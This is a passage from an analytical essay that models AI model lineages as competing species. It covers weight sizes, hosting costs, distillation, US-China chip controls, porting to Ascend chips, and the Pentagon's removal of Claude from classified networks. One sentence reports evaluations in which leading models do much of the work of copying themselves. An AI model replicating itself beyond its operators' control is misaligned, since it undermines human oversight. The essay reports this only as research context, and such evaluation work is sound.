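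An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second carries those files in 21 minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits a second takes 35 hours. Other large models of 2026 are in the same range. *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI, reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. That model also has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its files are probably about as large. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running that Chinese model, lists its files at about 960 gigabytes, which would take 13 minutes to move at 10 gigabits a second.

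Downloading from Hugging Face is free, but cloud companies often charge for data that leaves their networks. At an assumed price of 5 cents a gigabyte, sending one copy of Kimi K3 costs $78.

### The cost of running each copy

The chips that run a model normally have to hold all of it in memory. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4 per cent, for each token (a word or part of a word). This makes each answer cheaper, but the selection changes from one token to the next. The cloud company Thunder Compute points out that models of this type still need enough memory for all their parameters.

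vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. The model barely fits on one server with eight B300s. With the smaller B200 it needs at least 16 chips, because eight of them have at most 1,536 gigabytes of memory, slightly less than the files take up. Moonshot's own advice is to use at least 64 chips, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. A group that large can serve many users at once, so it may cost less per user even though it costs more to set up.

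Hyperstack used 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips to run the model, which together rent for $64 an hour. At that price, the $78 assumed for sending the files would pay for 73 minutes of use. A year of continuous use would cost $560,640, about 7,200 times as much as sending the files.

Electricity is a small part of that rent. If each chip draws 700 watts, the limit for the most powerful H100s, and cooling and other equipment add half as much again, the 32 chips need about 34 kilowatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs about $29,000 a year.

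NVIDIA describes a family of models from the French company Mistral that ranges from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version takes up 8 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a good laptop. If the laptop costs $1,500, lasts three years and draws 100 watts around the clock, running the model costs about $590 a year, including electricity.

| | Kimi K3 | Model with 8 billion parameters |
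|---|---|---|
| File size | 1,561 GB | 8 GB |
| Transfer at 10 gigabits a second | 21 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Transfer at 100 megabits a second | 35 hours | 11 minutes |
| Cost of sending one copy | $78 | $0.40 |
| Hardware | 32 H100 chips | One laptop |
| Cost of running it for a year | $560,640 | $590 |
| Running cost divided by copying cost | 7,200 | 1,500 |
| The same ratio, counting only electricity | 380 | 220 |

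The first ratio is about five times as high for Kimi K3 as for the small model, but the cost of copying is negligible for both. Who already has the hardware matters more. Millions of people own a computer that can run the small model, while few organisations have 32 idle H100s to run Kimi K3. Running the small model for an hour a day on a computer someone already owns adds less than $4 a year in electricity costs.

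### Arrival is quick and establishment is slow

Once the chips are available, starting a large model takes little time. Hyperstack's copy was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the company started the software. Even if the download took additional time, the whole process would take about half an hour on a 10-gigabit connection. So for large models, the colonisation rate c from the patch model depends mainly on how many organisations have free chips, permission and a use for the model.

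An invented example shows how these requirements combine. Suppose that each organisation running a large model leads 20 others to consider it during an average stay. If one in ten has the chips, half of those get approval, and half of those still want the model after a trial, c is 0.5. With e = 1, the lineage dies out, even though any of the 20 could download the weights within two days. If a hosting company supplies the chips for everyone, c rises to 5, whereas doubling the download speed doesn't change c with or without the hosting company.

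Hosting can therefore remove the biggest obstacle, but it may need the developer's permission. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, anyone may download the model, adapt it and use it commercially, but companies need a separate licence to offer it as a service. All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors, so organisations without such a server depend on the hosts that Mistral approves. In current evaluations, leading AI models can do much of the work of copying themselves, but these controlled tests don't show that the copies could keep obtaining hardware elsewhere.

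Demand is scarce too. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) summarises a Hugging Face report on the first seven months of 2026. Of the nearly 3 million public model pages on Hugging Face, 85.6 per cent had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. Many of the rarely downloaded models are probably experiments or minor variants that nobody expected to spread, but they were as easy to copy as successful models of the same size.

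### Whether small models are better colonisers

Small models account for most downloads. In the same Hugging Face report, as theCUBE Research notes, models with fewer than a billion parameters have 83 per cent of all-time downloads among models that state their size, while those above 100 billion have about 1 per cent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models, excluding other kinds such as image generators, and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters had about 75 per cent of the downloads.

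These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of being small. Lambert and Brand point out that automated software tests download small models repeatedly, while a company can run a large deployment from a single download. Developers also release more small models. According to Greverse, a website summarising an earlier Hugging Face report, the top models with 1 to 9 billion parameters get only about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion, after adjusting for the number of releases.

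A large model can also spread quickly without many downloads if hosting companies offer it. Xiaomi released the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025. By January it accounted for 27.2 per cent of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand measured on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Small size is therefore a clear advantage when users run the weights themselves, but a much smaller one when they use the model through a host.

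Whether this creates a tradeoff between lineages depends on what each developer releases. Wallstreetcn reports that Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Zhipu have concentrated on large models, while Alibaba's Qwen comes in many sizes. A weaker lineage that specialises in small models would have a speed advantage over Moonshot's lineage, but not over a strong lineage that also has good small models.

### Cheaper hardware and smaller files

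Small models have a spatial refuge wherever large ones can't run, and falling hardware prices shrink that refuge. The Czech technology site Letem světem Applem reports in *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026) that Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Apple said four of these computers together produced more than 36 tokens a second. Four would also have enough memory for Kimi K3's files, but they might not run it at a useful speed.

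Compression has a similar effect. Thunder Compute estimates that Mistral's 675-billion-parameter model needs about 710 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter and 355 at four. But Kimi K3 already uses four bits, so converting it to another four-bit format would save almost nothing. Using fewer bits would probably make its answers worse.

The patch model can show how much such changes matter. Let f be the share of patches with enough hardware for the stronger lineage, and suppose that the weaker one can run anywhere. The stronger lineage still takes over any patch it can use, so it settles at f − e/c₁. The weaker lineage can then grow from a few patches if

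c₂·[(1 − f)/e + e/(c₁²·f)] > 1

Each term in the brackets multiplies the chance of landing in one kind of patch by the average length of stay there. The first term covers patches that the stronger lineage can't use, and the second covers those it can use but doesn't occupy. If f = 1, the formula gives the earlier threshold, c₂ > c₁²/e. With e = 1 and c₁ = 10, the weaker lineage needs the following rates.

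| Share of patches that can run the stronger lineage | Rate the weaker lineage must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 75% | 3.8 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

As long as a quarter of the patches remain out of the stronger lineage's reach, the weaker one can survive even if it spreads at less than half its rival's speed. The rate it needs rises sharply when few such patches are left, growing more than fivefold as the share suitable for the stronger lineage goes from 90 to 99 per cent.

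Better hardware may not raise f for the strongest models, however, because developers can use it to build larger ones. A desktop computer that can run last year's best model may be unable to run this year's. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest open model from a Chinese laboratory had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to Wallstreetcn.

Remote service can remove the refuge much sooner, because it brings f close to 1 wherever it is available and affordable. Small models are then left mostly with work that has to stay offline, work on data that users won't send to someone else's server, and tasks too simple to justify paying for a larger model.

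### Abilities that spread without weights

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, avoids much of the cost of moving and running a large model. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspected distillation exchanges. If an exchange averages 8 kilobytes, or a little over a thousand words, they add up to 1.6 terabytes, about as much as Kimi K3's weights. This data is also easy to send. The developer mainly needs access to the service, money for the answers and chips for training. At an assumed 2 cents per exchange, the answers would cost $4 million.

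A distilled model can be much smaller than its teacher. DeepSeek started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama and trained several models on answers from its 671-billion-parameter R1. Lambert and Brand's lists of the most downloaded models include a 32-billion-parameter Qwen version with 24.7 million downloads and a 70-billion-parameter Llama version with 4.6 million. Together they have more downloads than the original R1, which has 24.8 million. Some of R1's abilities thus reached computers that could not run R1. But the distilled models descend from Qwen's and Llama's weights, so those lineages gained those patches, even though DeepSeek's name is on the files.

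Distillation can undermine a barrier in the same way. A government may keep a foreign lineage out, or a developer may refuse to serve a country, while a local developer still obtains enough of the foreign model's answers to improve its own. The foreign lineage gains no users from this and loses part of the advantage it would have if the barrier fell. In the earlier calculation, a newcomer with a growth advantage of s = 2 needed 4.6 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent of a patch. If distillation reduced its advantage to 0.5, it would need more than 18 years.

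Training on a rival's answers helps a weaker lineage only up to a point. A local developer that relies on those answers can train on each new release only after it comes out, so its model tends to stay behind the rival's. If the two models were otherwise equal in price and offerings, the rival's would eventually win in an open market. To close the gap, the local developer would have to add improvements of its own.

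Blocking the rival's service cuts off new answers but doesn't affect those already collected, which are ordinary files that other developers can copy as easily as open weights. The collected answers lose value as the rival's model improves, so a block harms a local developer more the longer it lasts.

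## Do separate chips and clouds favour separate lineages?

Model weights and the answers used for distillation cross borders as ordinary files, but chips have to be shipped, so customs officers can stop them. By late 2026 both the United States and China restricted the chip trade. Chinese developers increasingly run their models on Huawei's Ascend chips, which need different software from Nvidia's. If the Ascend chips and software suit Chinese models better than foreign ones, they give Chinese lineages a home advantage. Otherwise, only laws and company policies are keeping foreign models out.

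### How the two chip supplies came apart

The US introduced export controls on advanced AI chips for China in 2022. It still bars Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell the older H200 case by case. One condition, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), caps shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity that goes to US customers for domestic use.

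Few H200s reached China even after the US government allowed their sale. The Chinese government wants technology companies to use domestic processors, and in November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for its approval. Several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already been refusing most deliveries before then, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

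Renting chips abroad used to be a way round the controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as data centres there served customers in China. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued the rule on remote computing in November to close this route. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses the controlled chips to give Chinese-owned companies computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

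With 32 H100s per copy, as in Hyperstack's installation, 750 chips could run 23 copies of Kimi K3. Training such a model takes far more chips. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports an estimate that training Kimi K3 took thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. The rule therefore mainly threatens the training of new Chinese models. It should have little effect on the spread of existing ones, because an American host that runs Kimi K3 for its own customers isn't supplying computing power to a Chinese company.

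Huawei is the main domestic alternative, but its individual chips are slower. The US rule scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. If 750 H100s reach the limit of 12 million, each scores 16,000, which means about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026) gives the older Ascend 910B a top speed of 256 trillion operations a second, roughly a quarter of that.

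Huawei makes up for some of this by linking many chips into "super-nodes". City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that it has deployed more than 1,000 of these with its 910C chip. If each has 384 chips, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system, they contain more than 384,000 in total. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The next chip, the 960DT, should arrive in the first quarter of 2027, and Huawei says each generation will have roughly double the computing power of the last.

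Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admits it can't keep up with demand. According to Inc. Russia, Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and blamed a shortage of components. Chinese lineages have a hardware supply that Washington can't easily cut off, but they compete with one another for it.

### What has to change before a model runs on Ascend

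A chip with enough memory can store any model's weights, but to run the model, engineers may have to change the number format, the low-level routines, the serving software and the communication between chips.

The first obstacle is the number format. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and stores most of them in four bits each, but the Ascend 910B directly multiplies 16-bit numbers and eight-bit whole numbers. Its software can unpack shorter numbers each time it needs them, but the chip's slower units do that work and can hold up the faster ones. Engineers can instead convert the whole file in advance, which roughly doubles the memory each copy needs. The model would take up 142 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, while an eight-bit version made for Ascend takes up about 300.

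The low-level routines control how the chip carries out each step of the calculation. Nvidia's chips automatically keep recently used data close to the units that need it. On Ascend, programmers have to move much of the data into small local stores themselves, so *Ascend-RaBitQ* (2026), a paper on a search program, concludes that GPU code can't be ported directly. One of these stores typically holds only about 192 kilobytes, according to *ENEC* (2026).

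Steps that read data in an irregular order lose the most efficiency. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes the further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept the units that perform it busy more than 90 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's sparse attention, which picks out the relevant parts of a long text, took about a quarter of the computing time, but the units doing its arithmetic were active for only about a tenth of the time it ran.

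Large models also run on many chips at once, so the chips have to exchange intermediate results. Huawei provides its own communication software in place of Nvidia's. In the institute's first profile of the training run, communication took up 52 per cent of the chips' working time. The team then divided the model differently, overlapped more of the work and rewrote slow routines. These changes raised the share of the chips' theoretical speed that went into useful calculation from 11.67 to 34.22 per cent. Without them, finishing the training in the same time would have needed nearly three times as many chips.

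Finally, serving software has to accept users' requests and share the chips among them. vLLM, one such program, has a separate version for Ascend chips. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) tested this version on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips, and had to apply twelve patches to get DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a variant that also processes images working. Some faults appeared only when real requests arrived, after the software had started normally, and others silently corrupted the answers.

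Total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell when there were six or more. Intermittent chip faults stopped the service, so Yu used a program that checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Both models eventually worked, and the image model scored at least as well on tests as it had in the software it was built with. Yu concludes that engineering work, more than the price of the chips, dominates the total cost.

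These results come from one machine, an early version of the software and two unusually demanding models. Yu expects later releases to fix several of the faults. The difficulties aren't unique to Chinese chips, so the software boundary is partly between Nvidia and all other chipmakers. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes the work needed to get correct answers and good speed from the same model on older chips made by AMD, Nvidia's American rival. After that work, four AMD accelerators produced 89 tokens a second for one user and 1,327 for 64 users at once.

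### Where Chinese models are trained

A model that runs on Ascend chips may have been trained on other chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek tested a method for overlapping communication with calculation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. For general use, the method made models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. DeepSeek published the code written for Nvidia. The test shows that DeepSeek prepared part of its software for both kinds of chip, but it isn't evidence that the company trained V4 on Ascend.

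The weights suggest that it used Nvidia's chips. Before training begins, software fills a model with random numbers, and their arrangement depends on how many processor cores share the task. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group, searched for hardware that would reproduce those traces. Its report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, describes matches with Blackwell chips in six models released since April 2026, including both sizes of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The group also tested its method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and got every one right.

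A match identifies the chips that created the starting numbers. A developer could in principle have trained the model on different chips, although that seems unlikely for so many models. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) points out that the findings don't show where the chips were or whether anybody broke the law. The group considers specially configured AMD chips the only alternative, and it ruled them out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

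The Shenzhen project shows that Ascend chips can be used to further train a very large existing model. Training one from scratch takes much more computing power, and the leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia for it. Their lineages can therefore persist on Ascend, but many of their new models are first trained on American hardware. If the US cut off that hardware completely, existing models would keep running, but new ones would come more slowly, as Moonshot expects for its own releases. Rival lineages outside China would continue to improve in the meantime.

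### A test for a home advantage

Suppose a Chinese model and a foreign one give equally good answers, but on Nvidia chips a million tokens cost $1.00 with the Chinese model and $0.90 with the foreign one. The foreign model is then the stronger competitor on those chips. Whether the Chinese model has a home advantage depends on how much each model's cost rises on Ascend chips. These invented figures show two possibilities.

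| | Cost on Nvidia | Cost on Ascend if both rise by 50% | Cost on Ascend if the foreign model's doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | $1.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Foreign model | $0.90 | $1.35 | $1.80 |

If moving to Ascend raises both models' costs by half, the foreign model would still win there unless a barrier restricts customers' choice. If the foreign model's cost doubles, the Chinese model wins on Ascend even when customers can choose freely. The Chinese model can win without a barrier only if the move raises the foreign model's cost by at least 11 per cent more than its own. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these increases for open-weight models, although anyone with both kinds of chip could make one.

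The indirect evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's sparse attention suits Ascend badly even though a Chinese company designed it, and a simpler foreign model built mostly on matrix multiplication might be easier to port. But the Ascend version of vLLM already contained code written specifically for DeepSeek-V4 when Yu began patching it, and a foreign model without such code would need more work at the start. For now, any advantage Chinese models have on Ascend probably comes more from this software support than from the chips themselves. Chinese developers also have a reason to design future models around Ascend's strengths, since DeepSeek will soon depend on 160,000 of the chips.

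That kind of advantage may not last. Once someone has ported a foreign open-weight model and published the code, everyone can use it. The Shenzhen team also built an AI agent that writes and tunes Ascend routines. If such agents become good enough, porting will take little work for any lineage, and the difference between the hardware patches will shrink even if no chips cross the border.

Only the developers of closed American models could port them. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private and don't install them on Huawei's Ascend chips, GPT and Claude can't run in Huawei's data centres, however well they might perform there. This barrier depends on company policy and the laws that shape it, so easier porting wouldn't remove it.

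Beijing's limits on foreign chips could gradually turn the barrier into a difference in how well lineages perform on each side. The limits keep customers on Ascend, which gives Chinese developers a reason to tune their models for it. If tuning gave Chinese lineages a lasting advantage s on that hardware, they could keep a stable share of it, 1 − m/s by the earlier formula, despite some leakage m. But the same limits could slow the training of new Chinese models, and tuning would help little if those models fell too far behind.

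### Chinese models on American hardware

Separate chips restrict Chinese open-weight lineages much less than they restrict closed American ones. Hosts outside China already run Kimi K3 on American chips, and DeepSeek-V4 runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. A Chinese lineage can therefore occupy both Ascend data centres and American clouds.

A Chinese developer's position resembles that of the weaker species in Amarasekare and Nisbet's model, whose refuge also supported a population in the shared patch. The developer can earn money at home while foreign hosts supply the computing power for its models elsewhere. Its models still have to win customers from American ones in those foreign clouds, because separate chips don't protect them there.

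This wider range takes extra work because developers have to support several kinds of hardware. If DeepSeek one day wrote its best routines only for Ascend, its models would probably become slower or more expensive on American clouds until others rewrote the code. The lineage could then gain a stronger advantage at home but lose some of its users abroad.

### Who controls the computing power elsewhere

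Many other governments want AI that they control. Whether their countries are separate patches depends on which level of "compute sovereignty" one uses. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three levels in a paper (listed on a Chinese research site as *人工智能计算主权*). A country may have AI data centres on its territory, its own companies may own them, or its own companies may make the chips inside. The paper covers nine cloud providers that together have about 70 per cent of the world market.

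By their count, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the providers had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, and 132 of those contained AI chips. These were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure suitable for training. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains that an earlier census by Lehdonvirta's group led to the labels Compute North for countries that can develop AI, Compute South for those equipped mainly to run it, and Compute Desert for those with neither capability. The figures cover only public clouds, not private or government data centres.

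The 33 countries look much less independent at the other two levels. The American and Chinese governments may have legal power over data centres that their companies own abroad, and both countries have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored there. European cloud providers matter within their own region but not globally. At the level of chips, Nvidia, AMD and Huawei link most of these countries to either the United States or China.

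When countries share chip suppliers, a lineage's refuges fail together. Suppose a lineage runs in all 33 countries, and each supply of chips lasts ten years on average before somebody cuts it off. If every country had an independent supply, the last one would fail after about 41 years on average. That would fall to 15 years if the whole world had two suppliers, and to ten if it had one. Chips already in place would keep working for a while after each cut-off, but that wouldn't change the order of the three results.

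The November rule is an example of such a link, because one decision in Washington changed the supply of hardware to five countries at once. The rule requires licences to send advanced American chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the US if the exporter or other supplier reports the transaction (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, which could give those countries a second supplier, though they would have to adapt their models twice to use both.

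### Whether state programmes create separate patches

State-backed AI programmes mostly buy from the same few companies. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, declared that every country needs sovereign AI, and that Nvidia has supplied hardware for it in countries including Denmark, Thailand and New Zealand. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI. These products can give a country more control over its data, data centres and locally run models, but they often rearrange its dependence on foreign suppliers.

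Such control can still protect a local lineage. A government that owns a data centre can reserve it for a domestic model, require ministries to use that model and keep it running if a foreign company withdraws its service. But standard Nvidia chips don't give the domestic model a hardware advantage, because foreign open-weight models run on them equally well. The domestic model has to win through its language skills, its price or a rule that favours it.

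A state programme doesn't always create a new lineage either. If a government pays a local company to adapt Qwen or Llama to the national language, the country gets a model it can run without anyone's permission, but a foreign lineage gains the patch. To add a separate lineage, the programme would have to train its own model from scratch. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* estimates that developing and deploying frontier models costs billions of dollars in computing power, data and engineers. Smaller models cost less, and a government might accept a weaker one for work it doesn't want to entrust to a foreign lineage.

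## Models inside isolated networks

A government that runs AI in its own data centre can also put it on an air-gapped network, as armed forces and intelligence agencies do for classified work. Such a network could shelter a weaker lineage because remote services can't reach it, but the network's operator decides which models to install and remove. In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Claude, although some of its staff considered it the best model they had.

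### How a model gets in

Staff can carry the weights in on a drive or send them through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. At 1 gigabit a second, Kimi K3's files would take about three and a half hours to pass through. The network also needs enough chips of its own to run the model.

Approval takes much longer. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system on military or classified networks could take 12 to 18 months. If developers release a new model every six months, a model that takes that long to certify will be two or three releases out of date when it enters use.

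The operator also needs a licence. The developer of a closed model has to agree to supply the weights and may limit their use. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, according to an Anthropic court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Operators can usually run open-weight models such as Mistral Large 4 without negotiating with the developer.

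Many private installations keep an outside connection, which makes them easier to update but gives outsiders more control.

| Type of installation | How a new version arrives | Who can stop the model running |
|---|---|---|
| Government cloud with an outside connection | The cloud company adds it | The customer, the cloud company or the developer |
| Customer's own hardware with an outside connection | The customer downloads it or the supplier sends it | The customer, and the supplier if it has remote access |
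| Air-gapped network | Someone carries it in or sends it through a diode | Whoever runs the network |

A closed developer can usually withdraw all its copies at once, but the last row is an exception. A federal judge found in August that Anthropic had no back door to the models it had supplied for national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Anthropic could refuse to supply newer versions, but it could not switch off the copies already in those systems.

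### Which models are inside, and how old they are

Microsoft installed GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies in May 2024, about 14 months after the model's public release. Google has offered Gemini models for air-gapped data centres since August 2025. Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere also supply models that customers can run on their own hardware, with or without an internet connection. Providers rarely publish which version each isolated customer runs, so it is hard to tell whether a 14-month lag is typical.

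US officials said in September 2025 that Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (2025). CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that in March 2026 Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

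Newer versions can reach government users faster when the network has an outside connection. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 became available on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Only public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's checks may use the model. GovCloud can handle data covered by US arms-export rules. It isn't air-gapped, and Amazon runs separate regions for secret and top-secret work.

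A network's rules can make even a recent model less useful. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), one official said that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, and blamed missing features. GenAI.mil users could not build agents, connect the model to their inbox or let other programs send it requests.

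That is one person's impression, but a twelvefold difference is large. Such rules could also narrow the gap between lineages, because a developer whose models are ahead mainly as agents loses that lead on a network that doesn't allow them.

### Older versions or weaker lineages

A delay that applies equally to every lineage doesn't help the weaker ones. Suppose a rival's newest model is always about as good as the leader's was six months earlier. If both wait a year for approval, users inside the network choose between the leader's year-old model and the rival's, which is about as good as the leader's was 18 months ago, so the leader still wins.

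The weaker lineage has the better model inside only if it gets through approval sufficiently faster. Let a₁ be the leader's approval time, a₂ the rival's, and d the time by which the rival trails outside. The rival is ahead inside the network if

a₂ + d < a₁

If the leader waits 12 months for approval and a rival waits three, a rival that trails by six months is effectively three months ahead inside the network. A government could create this difference by giving domestic models priority. If it bans the leader, a₁ is infinite, and the leader cannot displace any approved rival, however far behind that rival is.

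The technology that survives on isolated networks is usually an old version of a successful product. Microsoft ended general support for Windows XP in April 2014. A year later the US Navy still had about 100,000 workstations running XP or other Microsoft products of similar age, and some of the affected systems were on its classified network. It paid Microsoft $9.1 million for further security updates. In 2016 the US nuclear forces still relied partly on a 1970s IBM computer that used eight-inch floppy disks. Microsoft and IBM had both dominated their markets.

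Before the removal, the Pentagon's classified systems similarly depended on one lineage, which was also among the strongest outside those systems. Its replacements come from OpenAI and xAI, and the Pentagon has also signed a contract with Google. The change may have increased the number of lineages on these networks, but all of these lineages already had large markets elsewhere.

Grok may be a partial exception. In March an IT contractor told Military Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question and that Claude was the best model. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who was defending Claude's removal, said that military users found Grok much faster than both Claude and ChatGPT. If the contractor was right about quality, Grok gained ground on these networks partly because a stronger rival was removed, though speed may matter more than consistency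 for some missions.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The dispute began over licence terms. According to Anthropic's petition, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The company says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave them six months to complete the change, according to Engadget's *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk in early March. A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove its products and required contractors to stop using them in Pentagon work. Only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions,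 and only for critical work with no viable alternative.

Removing the model meant rebuilding what people had made with it. Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, included prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Some staff went back to searching large sets of data by hand in Excel, so for a short time no model did those tasks. Others delayed the change or prepared to return to Claude if the dispute ended.

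The 180-day period ended on 2 September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Several also described Claude as part of Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that Maven had already moved.

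By the slowest account, the Pentagon took about seven months to replace most of its use of Claude, much less than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had estimated for certification. Embedding a model deeply in a network's software therefore protected it only briefly once the department wanted to remove it.

Two courts reached different conclusions about the order because they applied different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government-wide ban, and on 27 August she ruled it unlawful. Her decision left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude.

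According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, as the procurement law uses the word, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require bad intent. This reasoning could apply far beyond Anthropic, since other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. It gives the Pentagon grounds to choose models based on what they refuse to do, even if that excludes the most capable one.

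On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to take Claude back.

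Michael still called Anthropic a supply chain risk on 20 November. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he was asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all and answered, "Not for sort of war activities". He also ruled out supply-chain work and the tasks that Anthropic refuses to allow, but these denials are narrower than October's statement that all use had stopped.

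The appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the federal government outside the Pentagon (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), and Mythos reached GovCloud after the ruling. So Claude lost access to the Pentagon's networks but kept it in other parts of the government. A lineage without other customers could have fallen out of use.

### How small these patches are

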